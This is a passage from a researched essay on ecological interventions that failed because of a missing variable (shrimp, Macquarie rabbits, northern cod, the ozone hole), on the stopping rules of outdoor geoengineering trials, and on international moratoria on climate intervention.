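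Nobody has a practical way to remove the shrimp from a lake of this size, and an attempt to restock kokanee in the 1990s failed. The shrimp also fed young lake trout, an introduced predator that then multiplied and displaced the native bull trout. *Lake trout (Salvelinus namaycush) suppression for bull trout (Salvelinus confluentus) recovery* (2016) estimates that cutting adult lake trout by 75% would reduce predation on bull trout by 90%, but would take three times the existing fishing effort.

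Efforts to suppress lake trout in Flathead Lake continue 45 years after the shrimp arrived. Crews set nets four days a week from March to December, and anglers compete for prizes in two events of about 60 days each, according to Bonneville Power Administration's *Nonnative Fish Suppression in Flathead Lake* (2026). Anglers in the spring 2026 event had removed 30,188 lake trout by 1 May, according to Angela Montana's *2026 Spring Mack Days* (2026). Managers also want to keep enough lake trout for anglers, so they have to balance suppression against a fishery that the shrimp helped to create.

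Kokanee in Kootenay Lake declined in the 1970s, partly because new dams trapped nutrients upstream. Managers began fertilising the lake in 1992, although a model described by Thompson (1999) had suggested that the extra food might go to the shrimp and speed up the kokanee's decline.

In the 1960s, an AI system trained on stocking records and fish growth would probably have recommended adding more shrimp, because its best-documented example would have been Kootenay. A system also trained on biology papers might have done better, since a 1960 study had described the shrimp's nightly migration in two of the Great Lakes. The easiest way to test for this migration was to haul a net through a stocked lake at noon and again at midnight. When researchers did this at Flathead in August 1988, every shrimp in the midday sample came from the bottom.

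### Cats, rabbits and a discontinued virus

People brought cats, rabbits, rats and mice to Macquarie Island, which lies between New Zealand and Antarctica. By one estimate the cats killed 60,000 seabirds a year, so Tasmania's parks service set out to eradicate them and finished in 2000. Since 1978 it had controlled the rabbits with Myxoma virus, and the vegetation had grown back. The service expected seabirds to return and the vegetation to keep recovering. A 1996 plan included money for more virus in case rabbits increased without cats.

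The plan did not allow for a failure in the virus supply. Dowding, Murphy and colleagues report in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island* that the island could get no new stocks from early 1999 to late 2000. The manufacturer then made a final batch, due to expire in April 2002, and staff used it over smaller and smaller areas until it ran out in 2006.

Rabbit numbers rose rapidly between 2001 and 2005. By 2007, vegetation had changed across nearly 40% of the island, according to Innovations Report's *While the cat's away*. Regular counts showed the increase within a few years, but money for a full control programme came much later.

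Rabbit counts are uncertain, so it is hard to say how unusual the outbreak was. Dowding and colleagues cite estimates of 50,000 to 150,000 rabbits between 1956 and 1978, whereas *Introduced species and extreme weather as key drivers of reproductive output* gives about 300,000 for 1977 and 30,000 or fewer by the late 1980s. On the original survey plots, counts in 2005 and 2006 were about half those of 1978.

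Dana Bergstrom and colleagues blamed the outbreak on the removal of the cats. Dowding and colleagues objected that the island had lost its cats and most of its virus at nearly the same time, and that the original analysis had treated the virus as simply present or absent. Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues replied in *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*. They added the number of rabbits staff shot with virus-soaked pellets each year to the analysis, attributed 20,000 to 40,000 extra rabbits to the loss of the cats, and called the effect of the virus small.

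The second conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the small figure is for a single pellet hit. In the version of their model where the virus had a significant effect, 500 hits in a year would lower rabbit numbers by about a third, enough to cancel the increase from removing the cats. The analysis covers at most 16 years, and Bergstrom and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on how widespread the virus was among the rabbits. Removing the cats probably contributed, but the records aren't enough to establish how much.

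The damage was largely reversible. A campaign costing about A$25 million cleared the island of rabbits, rats and mice by 2014, and much of the vegetation has since grown back, but the poisoned bait also killed more than 2,000 native birds. Dowding and colleagues dispute that the campaign should be counted as a cost of removing the cats, because the parks service had always intended to deal with the other pests once it had the techniques. They also point to gains that the vegetation surveys left out, such as grey petrels breeding on the island in 2000 after an absence of more than 80 years.

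An AI model of cats and rabbits could have predicted that rabbits might increase, but the 1996 plan had already predicted this. No ecological record showed that the manufacturer would later stop making the virus. The easiest precaution was to require a guaranteed supply of the virus before killing the last cats. Regular blood tests on rabbits would also have shown whether the virus was still spreading.

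### How catch rates hid the decline of northern cod

Northern cod live off Newfoundland and Labrador. Catches peaked at about 810,000 tonnes in 1968, with foreign trawlers taking most of the fish. Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles in 1977, and its scientists expected the stock to rebuild if boats took about a fifth of the fishable cod each year. They estimated the stock from research surveys at randomly chosen sites and from how much commercial trawlers caught per hour.

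Trawler catch rates stayed high while the stock fell. The missing variable was the area the cod occupied, since a trawler's catch depends on how densely fish are packed where it fishes:

catch per hour ∝ number of cod / area they occupy

If the cod stock and its range both shrink by 80%, the catch per hour stays the same. In 1999, George Rose and David Kulka showed that something similar had happened. As the cod declined, the survivors crowded together and the trawlers followed them. Better fish-finding equipment made the catch rates even more misleading.

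Inshore fishers noticed the problem first, because they used fixed traps and could not follow the fish. In 1986, biologists working for them warned that the official estimates were too high. Government scientists reached a similar view in 1989, when they found that boats had been taking at least twice the intended share. The fisheries minister set the quota for that year at 235,000 tonnes, although the target rate called for 125,000.

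Canada closed the cod fishery in July 1992. Scientists later estimated that the spawning stock had fallen from about 1.6 million tonnes in 1962 to tens of thousands of tonnes by the closure. About 30,000 people in Newfoundland lost their work, and one federal aid programme had a budget of C$1.9 billion. The government had planned a two-year closure but did not formally end the moratorium until 2024, although it allowed small inshore fisheries from the late 1990s to 2003 and again from 2006. It then set a catch limit of 18,000 tonnes for 2024, about 2% of the 1968 catch. Scientists still disagree about how much cold water and a shortage of capelin, the cod's main prey, contributed to the collapse and the slow recovery.

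An AI system trained on trawler records could have forecast next year's catch rate accurately while badly overestimating the stock. With the survey data as well, it might have detected that the two sources were diverging, although an unusually high survey result in 1986 made the decline harder to see. The easiest check, mapping the fishing positions already in the trawlers' logbooks, would have shown that the area was shrinking. But by 1989 detecting the decline was no longer the main obstacle, and the minister could have ignored a better forecast.

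### Chemistry missing over Antarctica

The ozone hole is a clear planetary example of a missing variable, although it was a side effect of industry rather than a deliberate intervention. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, release ozone-destroying chlorine in the stratosphere. In 1984, a US National Academy of Sciences report estimated that continued CFC emissions would eventually reduce total ozone by 2–4%. This estimate came from models that used laboratory measurements of how gases react with each other.

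They lacked reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is locked up in hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which hardly affect ozone. During the Antarctic winter, clouds form in the extremely cold air, and the two compounds react on their particles:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes, while the nitric acid (HNO₃) stays on the particle. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the Cl₂ into chlorine atoms that rapidly destroy ozone.

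In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above Halley station had fallen from about 300 to about 200 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone overhead. The decline had begun in the late 1970s. Farman had noticed low readings several years before publishing, but wanted to rule out a faulty instrument first.

NASA's satellite software flagged ozone readings below 180 units as suspect but kept them, contrary to the common account that it missed the hole because it threw them away. In 1984, NASA scientists noticed a surge of flagged values from October 1983 and compared them with readings from a ground station at the South Pole. That station was wrongly reporting about 300 units because staff had made an error in operating its instrument. The scientists kept investigating and submitted a conference abstract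 on the low values before the British paper appeared, but the flag and the faulty comparison had delayed them.

Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and measurements from aircraft soon confirmed that chlorine was destroying ozone. Rich countries have since paid more than $4 billion into a fund that helps poorer ones replace the chemicals. The ozone layer is recovering, but slowly, because CFCs persist in the atmosphere for decades. A 2022 assessment for the United Nations projects that Antarctic ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066, about 80 years after the protocol.

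An emulator trained on the models of 1984 would have reproduced their omission, and one trained on earlier ozone records would have had no example of a hole. A system that searched the literature might have connected the clouds that satellites had already observed with the reactions of chlorine compounds that chemists had seen on the walls of laboratory vessels. It would probably also have suggested many other possible reactions that did not matter. Researchers at Halley had measured ozone inexpensively with a simple optical instrument since the 1950s, long before anyone expected a hole there.

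### How often interventions succeed

Four famous failures can't be used to estimate how often interventions fail. If 5% of interventions went badly wrong, and people wrote case histories about half of those but only 1% of the rest, about 72% of the case histories would describe failures. To estimate the real rate, researchers have to count every attempt, including the uneventful ones.

Biological control is the release of one species to suppress another. In 2016, Cock and colleagues published a count of the outcomes of 6,158 introductions of insects against insect pests up to 2010. About a third of the introductions established a population, and 10% achieved satisfactory control. The share of pests controlled was higher, at 172 of 588, or 29%, because people often tried several insects against the same pest. The most common failure was that the introduced insect died out.

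Serious side effects appear to be rare. Suckling and Sforza found in 2014 that more than 99% of the 512 species released against weeds had no known significant harmful effect on other plants. However, nobody monitored many of these releases closely, so some harm may have gone unnoticed. A species that controls a weed in one region can also cause harm in another. The cactus moth cleared prickly pear from vast areas of Australia, but after people released it in the Caribbean, it reached Florida, where it attacks native cacti.

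Eradication on islands has a better record. Spatz and colleagues reported in 2022 that 88% of 1,550 attempts to remove invasive vertebrates from 998 islands had succeeded. They defined success as the disappearance of the target species, so the removal of Macquarie's cats counts as one. In 2016, Holly Jones and colleagues found that eradicating mammals had benefited 596 populations of native animals and harmed eight. Their count is strong evidence that these projects usually help native animals, though it would not include damage to plants like that on Macquarie. Plants can benefit too. *Remotely Monitoring Change in Vegetation Cover on the Montebello Islands, Western Australia* reports that vegetation increased after managers removed rodents.

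Removing an unwanted species is more likely to cause surprises when other species have come to benefit from it. *The EICAT+ framework enables classification of positive impacts of alien taxa* cites a review of 87 introduced marine species or groups with large effects. For 63 of them, those effects were both harmful and beneficial, so removing any of these could take away a benefit along with the harm.

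The record for adding species to lakes is worse but less precise. Ryder and Kerr judge fish introductions in cold, nutrient-poor lakes "as likely to be damaging as successful", which is an expert opinion rather than a count. They think some outcomes could have been predicted, but they base this on three histories whose results they already knew. *Moving Toward a No-Analogue Future*, however, argues that past events in Flathead Lake help little in predicting the effects of new invaders there.

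The 88% figure is a reasonable base rate for removing rats from another small island, because people have done that hundreds of times with similar methods. A first attempt to cool the planet has no such record, and the rate for a broader category, such as "large environmental interventions", would not be relevant to it.

Managers of the shrimp programme could have tested how often the shrimp helped before stocking 100 lakes. The American Fisheries Society, introducing a 1988 collection of papers on the shrimp, criticises them for trying to fill an empty niche without first evaluating the side effects. If only one lake in ten responded as Kootenay did, managers who stocked five varied lakes and waited would have had a 92% chance of seeing no benefit in at least four of them. The shrimp would have stayed in those five lakes permanently, but the other lakes might have been spared.

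## Outdoor geoengineering trials and their stopping rules

Managers put shrimp into more than 100 lakes before finding out how often the shrimp helped. By contrast, three of the best-known outdoor geoengineering tests either never started or ended within weeks. The table compares them with an Arctic ice experiment that went ahead and with cloud seeding in Texas, which has run for decades under state licences.

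| Programme | Planned action | Who could refuse | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE (Britain, 2011–12) | Pump water up a hose to a height of 1 km | The public funder | The team cancelled before the funder gave approval |
| SCoPEx (Harvard, ended 2024) | Release a small plume of particles in the stratosphere | Harvard and the company hosting the flight | Opposition in Sweden, after which the team gave up |
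| Alameda (California, 2024) | Spray sea salt from a ship's deck for 20 weeks | The city, which leased out the site | A council vote |
| Arctic ice (Canada, from 2026) | Pump seawater onto less than 1 km² of sea ice | The funder, permit authorities and two communities | It went ahead |
| Cloud seeding (Texas) | Release particles into rain clouds in permitted areas | The state regulator | Flood risk, for a time in July 2025 |

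### SPICE and its stage gate

SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) was a £1.6 million project led by Matthew Watson of Bristol University. The idea was to send sulphur up a 20-kilometre pipe. The Engineer's *Cancellation for field study in climate-change project* reports that, for the trial, the team planned to fly a balloon at 1 kilometre, study how the wind moved it, and pump 100 kilograms of water an hour up a hose. That much water could not have affected the climate.

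The project had a stage gate, a point where work halts until a reviewer confirms that the team has met certain conditions. The organisers built it in from the start, according to an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre. If the project had passed the gate, a public consultation would have followed, and then the trial.

In 2011 the main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, delayed the trial after 60 organisations signed a petition against it. The delay was meant to be short, but winter weather would have kept the balloon on the ground until spring, according to Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring*. The council had still not approved the gate when the team cancelled the trial in 2012 (Physics World, *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*).

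Watson also pointed to the lack of international agreement on SRM research, according to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*. Another reason was a patent application for the balloon technology, which named two team members. The funders knew about the application before awarding the grant, but some of the team learned the details only much later. The Conversation's *Geoengineering trial cancelled* found no suggestion that the patent holders had acted inappropriately.

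The gate kept the trial from starting without permission, but it was not a stopping rule because it set no conditions for bringing the balloon down.

### SCoPEx and its advisory committee

Harvard professors David Keith and Frank Keutsch planned the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) to measure how particles behave in a plume. In 2019 Harvard set up an outside committee to advise on whether the experiment could proceed, and under what conditions. Its remit covered the quality of the science, the risks, how well the team managed them, and public engagement, according to DSG, a non-profit that works on public deliberation about solar geoengineering.

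The team wanted to test its equipment over Sweden in June 2021, without releasing any particles. The committee recommended suspending the flight until it could judge the results of public engagement in Sweden that included Indigenous people, and the Keutsch Group agreed. The Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight, according to Geoengineering Monitor's *The HOME! Alliance celebrates the defeat of a high-profile solar geoengineering experiment* (2024), a statement by campaigners against the project.

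When it closed, the SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) reported that the researchers had told it in late 2023 that they intended to suspend the whole project. Harvey (2024), in *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment*, attributes the lack of field tests to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents. The Swedish flight would have released no material, so a tighter limit on the amount could not have satisfied its opponents, who objected to where the research might lead.

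The committee left a framework of five reviews for future experiments, covering engineering safety, finances, law, scientific merit and public engagement. In *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*, its members argue that setting standard rules before anyone proposes a particular experiment would reduce tensions.

### A city says no

In spring 2024, researchers from the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from the deck of the USS Hornet, an aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, California. The work was part of a programme on marine cloud brightening (MCB). They planned three sprays a day, four days a week, for 20 weeks, but had not widely publicised the details.

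City leaders learned of the test from news reports. In early May they asked the university to pause it because it violated the city's lease with the museum, according to the Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment*. While still checking the chemicals in the spray, the City of Alameda said in *City responds to questions* that nothing so far indicated a threat to health or the environment. Its experts then found little to no risk. All five council members still voted in June to end the experiment, Begert (2024) reports in *California city votes to block solar geoengineering experiment*.

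The council therefore had a safety assessment, which did not recommend stopping the experiment. Residents can reasonably refuse to host an experiment that nobody told them about, but the vote is not evidence that the spray was dangerous. The vote also left the question of how well the sprayer worked partly unanswered.

### ARIA's written limits

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, set limits on outdoor experiments before choosing sites. Its *Programme oversight + governance* requires experiments to be small, release no toxic materials, and have effects that either disappear within 24 hours or are fully reversible. Teams must consult local communities and obtain an independent environmental and legal assessment. ARIA puts an experiment on hold if local support is insufficient.

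An independent Oversight Committee then reviews the plan, and ARIA's chief executive decides. The chief executive can overrule the committee but has to explain why in public, and its members are free to criticise the decision.

ARIA is funding five outdoor experiments. ARIA's *Environmental Information Regulations request* (2026), a reply to a member of the public, gives their status in April 2026:

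| Experiment | Limit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Thickening Arctic sea ice | Up to 1 km² per site in later seasons | Approved and under way |
| Brightening clouds over the Great Barrier Reef | 10 km by 10 km, for 6–8 hours a day over 5–6 weeks | Impact assessment, with other funding still needed |
| Spraying seawater in the UK | Bursts of 5–10 minutes at first | Not before 2028 |
| Charging droplets in fog in the UK | An area about the size of a football field | Winter 2027 at the earliest |
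| Exposing minerals to the stratosphere | Milligrams, with nothing released | Early design |

Some of the people involved worked on earlier trials. Hugh Hunt, an engineer on SPICE, leads the mineral experiment, and Keutsch is on the team. Shuchi Talati, who sat on Harvard's committee, now sits on ARIA's. The mineral experiment avoids the most contentious part of SCoPEx, because a glider will carry the samples up in a container and bring them back. For the same reason, it can't show how particles spread or clump in a plume.

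### Thickening the ice

By April, ARIA had approved only the ice experiment out of the five. Two teams, Real Ice and Arctic Reflections, pump seawater from below the ice and spread it on top, where it freezes. Real Ice ran a small first study in Alaska in January 2023, followed by two seasons at Cambridge Bay in northern Canada. In the 2024–25 season, flooded ice ended the winter up to 32 centimetres thicker than untreated ice, according to the Centre for Climate Repair's *New paper* (2026).

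Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, approved funding for the 2026 season in December 2025. ARIA's decision letter, *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025), requires an independent assessor to confirm that the teams followed all relevant laws, including those on Indigenous rights. A bad result would trigger a review. The teams must also tell local people how they will record dissent and how a community can withdraw its consent.

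Consultation changed the experiment as well as authorising it. In Qikiqtarjuaq, Elders and hunters warned that the proposed site would disturb areas where seals give birth, a risk the original plan had not handled properly. Arctic Reflections moved the experiment in response.

The letter does not specify any measured result, such as a fall in the algae under the ice, that would end the pumping, though local permits can add conditions. ARIA's plan meets only part of what staging requires. ARIA says the teams will expand to 1 km² only if early results suggest that the method is ecologically sound, but its description gives no threshold for "sound".

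The 24-hour limit also has a large exception for experiments that are "fully reversible", and ARIA sets no deadline for the reversal. The ice-thickening experiment has to qualify under this exception because the thickened ice is supposed to last into the summer. Reviewers judge reversibility before the work starts, when they can consider only known effects. The limit on area is more useful against unknown effects because it applies whatever goes wrong.

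### Phases borrowed from medicine

None of ARIA's experiments would release particles into the stratosphere. *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, 2026) describes a proposal by Dakota Gruener, who runs the research organisation Reflective, to test such releases in phases modelled on drug trials. In the first outdoor phase, researchers would release about 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide from an aircraft, less than 1.5% of what aviation emits daily, and follow the particles for a few days. In the second, they would track a larger release for months to see whether it went where models predicted. Each phase would have explicit criteria for stopping or continuing.

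Drug trials have a third phase, in which doctors test a treatment on many patients before regulators approve it. Gruener sees no equivalent for geoengineering, because researchers could answer the questions left after the second phase only by starting to cool the planet, increasing injections gradually over a decade or more. The sequence is therefore strictest about the particles and has no separate test of their effect on the climate.

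*A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) is a roadmap of 45 research activities, chosen by working backwards from the decision on whether anyone could ever use stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) responsibly. Such a plan could at least link each test to a choice that its result might change.

### A stopping rule in daily use

Cloud seeding in Texas has a rule for stopping work already in progress, which most of the geoengineering trials lack. Pilots release silver iodide or salt into growing clouds, where the particles help water collect into drops heavy enough to fall. Operators need a licence and a permit from the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation (TDLR). They must also advertise their plans in local newspapers for three weeks so that residents can ask for a hearing, according to TDLR's *Knowledge Base*. Six licences and six permits were in force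 in the 2025 financial year.

Cloud seeding operators work under suspension criteria, conditions that require them to stop seeding even if their customers want more rain. In California Insider's *What to Know About Cloud Seeding*, Augustus Doricko, head of the seeding company Rainmaker, lists a risk of flooding, a severe thunderstorm and overfull reservoirs.

The suspension criteria depend on the weather, which forecasters already monitor, so nobody has to prove that seeding caused the danger. Such proof is hard to get. TDLR cites a study that found 8–20% more rain in west Texas over ten years, but notes that nobody can compare a seeded cloud with the same cloud left alone. A rule that required evidence that seeding had worsened a flood might never take effect.

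On 2 July 2025, Rainmaker seeded clouds in Karnes County, Texas. Two days later, floods in central Texas killed more than 130 people, and social media users blamed the company. Its chief executive, Augustus Doricko, said that the seeded clouds had disappeared within about two hours, more than a day before the storm developed. He also said that Rainmaker had suspended work a day before the National Weather Service issued a flood warning, when one of the company's meteorologists noticed unusually moist air. In *Questions raised over role of cloud seeding in deadly Texas floods*, EBU Spotlight could not independently verify when the company stopped.

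Scientists rejected the accusation. Asked whether seeding could have caused the flood, Bart Geerts, a cloud-seeding researcher at the University of Wyoming, said "Definitively no" in Science Feedback's *Texas floods not caused by cloud seeding*. Geerts understood from the company that it had last seeded on 1 July, but TDLR and Doricko give 2 July. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion, but it shows why a stopping rule needs a public record of exactly when work stopped.

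Texas relies heavily on operators to keep that record. TDLR's *Weather Modification Penalties and Sanctions* allows the agency to fine an operator that fails a third time to keep one and to suspend its licence for up to a year. However, TDLR's *Weather Modification at a Glance* states that the agency carries out no inspections. All seven projects in the state temporarily stopped seeding after the floods, Agri-Pulse's *Texas suspends cloud seeding amid floods, speculation* reports. The ground was soaked, which was enough to justify stopping under the ordinary criteria. Texas readopted its weather-modification rules in March 2026 after a routine review.

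The rule appears to have worked in July 2025, if the company's account is right. But it protects against a known hazard, and a seeded cloud lasts only hours. Grounding SAI aircraft because of a flood forecast would come too late, since the particles already released would stay up for about a year.

### Stardust's requirements

Stardust, a company developing an SAI system, set out in April 2026 what any such system should be able to do. Its staff wrote *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements*, and the same requirements guide the company's own research. Stardust would benefit if governments adopted standards that its product already met. The main requirements are:

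- **Ground-level exposure:** Particle concentrations should be far below legal limits for fine dust. People's exposure should typically be 100 to 1,000 times lower than the highest level that caused no harm in tests.
- **Ozone:** The average change should be no more than 1 Dobson unit across most of the globe, and 3 units at high latitudes in spring.
- **Stratospheric temperature:** The tropical lower stratosphere should change by no more than 1.5°C, roughly as much as after large volcanic eruptions.
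- **Adjustment:** Operators should be able to change the forcing significantly within a month, and to predict it to within 10% over areas about 1,000 kilometres across.
- **Ramp-up:** A pilot phase should begin far below 0.3 watts per square metre and then reach about that level, while operators check the particles and the forcing against predictions.
- **Shutdown:** After a sudden halt, the forcing should fall by about 63% in a year and almost to zero in five. Operators should also be able to phase it out over years to a decade, to avoid a termination shock.

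The month is based on the atmosphere's fastest responses to a change in forcing, which take weeks. The 1,000 kilometres is roughly the distance over which stratospheric winds mix particles in a month.

Under these numbers, operators could add cooling quickly but could not remove it quickly if it were causing harm. If forcing falls by 63% in a year, it falls by only about 8% in the first month. Operators might also exceed the ozone limit without anyone being able to establish it, because 1 Dobson unit is, as the paper acknowledges, slightly below what scientists can currently measure as a trend. The paper also leaves for later how confident inspectors should be that a system complies, and how they would check.

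### Controlling the forcing and controlling the climate

Stardust's strictest demands apply to the forcing, which operators can calculate from the amount, size and position of the particles. People experience the climate's response, which also depends on clouds, oceans and winds:

response = forcing × response per unit of forcing

If the errors in the two factors are independent and not too large, their percentages combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

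total error ≈ √(forcing error² + error in response per unit²)

If operators know the forcing to within 10%, but know how strongly a region's rainfall responds only to within 50%, the total error is about 51%. Perfect control of the forcing would reduce it only to 50%.

The paper acknowledges that controllability "does not eliminate the climatic impact risks" and that significant uncertainty about regional responses is expected to remain for the foreseeable future. It also says that natural variability could hide the effects of SAI for years or decades. The pilot phase would not help much, because a test at 0.3 watts per square metre would need about 65 years to give even a rough estimate of its effect on global temperature, according to the formula MacMynowski and colleagues derived.

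Controllability, which Stardust presents as the key to mitigating "unknown unknowns", helps if a harm appears soon and fades as the forcing falls. Operators could also correct a known error, such as one hemisphere cooling more than the other. But they would need to know the cause of a harm to correct it by moving the particles elsewhere, and the new pattern might have unknown effects of its own. They could use fewer particles everywhere without knowing the cause, but a large programme could do this safely only over decades.

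Independent scientists can't yet judge whether Stardust's own system meets the requirements. Gruener told Roberts in March 2026 that the company had published no science. The April paper contains a promise of further papers but no test results for the company's particle. Gruener also considers the profit motive a structural problem, because no authority like the US Food and Drug Administration checks a company's claims before it sells to a government.

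### Private money and a closed meeting

Stardust announced in October 2025 that it had raised $60 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Lowercarbon Capital. ARIA's whole programme, with 22 research teams, has £56.8 million. A single company can therefore work on a similar scale to a national programme without having to publish its plans or answer to an oversight committee.

In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for three days to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field that is becoming more public but is still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. An initiative of the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy organised the meeting. Its director, Joshua Elliott, said the world had passed every reasonable threshold at which existing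 climate efforts could lead to a safe future.

The meeting was private, so communities that might later host a test could not hear what researchers and funders discussed. People may speak more frankly in private, and a meeting has none of the physical risks of an outdoor test. But in Alameda, poor communication beforehand had helped to end a test that the city's experts considered safe.

Openness alone would not produce agreement. In three simulated crises funded by ARIA, 35 academics, policy experts and campaigners played governments and other actors. *Who decides?* (ARIA, 2026) reports that no group agreed on how to govern stratospheric aerosol injection. Players representing states used the unclear line between research and deployment to protect their own experiments. A gradual ramp-up like Stardust's would make that line harder to draw, because each step is only slightly larger than the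 one before.

### Harm, consent and procedure

None of these programmes stopped because of measured harm. SPICE ended because of an unfinished approval procedure, a dispute over a patent and the lack of international rules. SCoPEx lacked consent in Sweden. Alameda's council first acted on a breach of procedure, then made a political decision despite its experts' reassurance. The suspensions in Texas came closest to a safety rule, but they were a response to dangerous weather rather than to damage from seeding.

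This is weak evidence that the trials were safe, since SPICE and SCoPEx released nothing and the spraying in Alameda had barely begun. It also means these trials never tested a rule for stopping when instruments detect harm. The researchers who fertilised Peter Lake did stop when their measurements crossed a preset boundary, but they were working on a small lake and could take measurements every five minutes.

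People can refuse consent to a trial without saying what will go wrong, which is useful when its failure modes are unknown. However, consent is an unreliable guide to safety, because people may reject a harmless spray or welcome a programme whose damage nobody is measuring.

Refusal also stops only people who need a grant, a site or a permit. The company Make Sunsets charges about $10 to release a small balloon of sulphur dioxide. Gruener says the amounts are far too small to cool the planet and that the company does no science. She worries that careful researchers will remain stuck in reviews while less scrupulous ones go ahead. Requiring everyone to have a licence, as Texas does for cloud seeding, would partly address this, but the Texas law covers only clouds and rain in the lower atmosphere.

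## Moratorium, non-use and permitted research

A city or a funder can stop a particular trial, but an intervention large enough to change the climate would affect countries that had no say in it. Governments have written a few international rules for such cases, including moratoria, which suspend an activity until certain conditions are met.

### What governments have agreed

The broadest rule comes from the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty with 196 parties. In 2008 the parties asked governments to prevent ocean fertilisation until there was an adequate scientific basis for it and a global system to control it. They exempted small studies in coastal waters, as long as researchers assessed the impacts first and sold no carbon credits.

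In 2010 the parties widened the rule to all climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity. Their definition covers technologies that deliberately reduce sunlight or take more carbon out of the atmosphere on a large scale. Small studies are exempt if they take place in a "controlled setting", are needed to gather specific data and follow a thorough assessment. The parties did not define "small" or "controlled", so it is unclear whether a study that releases a plume in the open air qualifies.

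The 2010 decision, which campaigners call a de facto moratorium, isn't legally binding. The parties only invited governments to consider it as guidance, and the United States has never joined the convention. Even the more firmly worded 2008 decision left governments a lot of discretion. Eight months later, Germany paused the LOHAFEX iron trial, commissioned reviews of the risks and then let it proceed in the open Southern Ocean.

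Pacific island states later secured a reaffirmation of the moratorium, according to the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Precaution Means Non-Use*, a statement by academics who want governments to renounce solar radiation modification (SRM). The parties met again in Yerevan in October 2026. The CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) does not list geoengineering among the main scientific topics they decided on, so the 2010 text appears to be unchanged.

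A 2013 amendment to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea, may one day provide a binding rule. It would require parties to stop people from placing matter in the sea for any listed kind of marine geoengineering, unless the listing allows a permit. Ocean fertilisation is the only kind listed so far, and only legitimate scientific research could get a permit. The list covers restricted techniques, so a technique that is not on it falls outside the amendment. The International Maritime Organization's web page *Marine geoengineering* wrongly describes it as a list of authorised methods. The definition of marine geoengineering also requires a potential for harmful effects, so someone has to suspect a harm before the rule applies.

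The amendment needs acceptance by 37 of the protocol's 55 parties. Dixon (2025), in *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025*, counts nine, three more than a year earlier. At that pace it would come into force in about 2035. Dixon also describes widespread concern about private projects that hope to sell carbon credits and may not have permits or share their science. According to the IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*, the parties planned to look for ways to list more techniques in 2026 and to discuss a ban on financial gain from experiments. The protocol does not cover stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). Marine cloud brightening (MCB) is a borderline case because ships would spray the salt into the air.

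Lazard notes that the UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on SRM, both proposed by Switzerland, and adopted neither. The first, in 2019, called for an assessment of geoengineering and its governance, which the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed as too restrictive. The second, in 2024, called for a group of experts on SRM, and African and Pacific states objected that this could make the technology seem legitimate.

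Some national and state bans are stricter, but they apply only within their own borders. Mexico announced a ban on SRM experiments in January 2023, after Make Sunsets released balloons there. Tennessee in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana in 2025, outlawed releasing substances into the air to change the weather, temperature or sunlight. In Florida this is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. The Florida law has no exemption for research and also forbids cloud seeding, which Texas licenses. By March 2026, some US organisations were resisting such bans, according to the newsletter Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026).

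### Four positions

People who want new rules for SRM disagree mainly about what researchers should be free to do outdoors.

| Position | Computer simulations | Small outdoor tests | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent non-use | Allowed as climate research, but without public money for developing the technology | Banned | Banned |
| Moratorium on deployment | Allowed | Allowed, with oversight | Suspended |
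| Size threshold | Allowed | Allowed below a fixed size | Suspended |
| Research first | Publicly funded | Publicly funded, with oversight | Decided later |

The campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement began with an open letter in 2022. By January 2026 more than 600 academics from 65 countries had signed it, according to the campaign's *Who opposes solar geoengineering*. They want governments to promise no public funding for development, no outdoor experiments, no patents, no deployment and no support for SRM in international institutions. The European Parliament called for a non-use agreement in December 2023. The campaign's best argument is political, so better data on particles would not weaken it. Someone would have to choose a temperature for the whole world, and the signatories believe no existing institution could do that fairly.

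A moratorium on deployment alone leaves more room for governments to change their minds. In 2023 the Climate Overshoot Commission, a group of mostly former political leaders, recommended a broader one that would also cover large outdoor experiments. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (April'2026)* (Geoengineering News, 2026) reports that the EU has also called for a moratorium. Governments could agree to a moratorium without first settling whether SRM could ever be acceptable, but they would still have to decide where a large experiment ends and deployment begins.

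Legal Planet's *Should there be a non-use agreement on solar geoengineering?* (2023) points out that many people who support doing research first doubt that deployment could ever be justified. In a May 2026 working paper, the UN Environment Programme similarly found that SRM is not currently a viable response to climate change, but considered further research prudent under globally coordinated oversight. Others are more enthusiastic. *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026) reports a leading scientist's argument that SRM should count as a serious option for cooling the planet.

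### A limit on size

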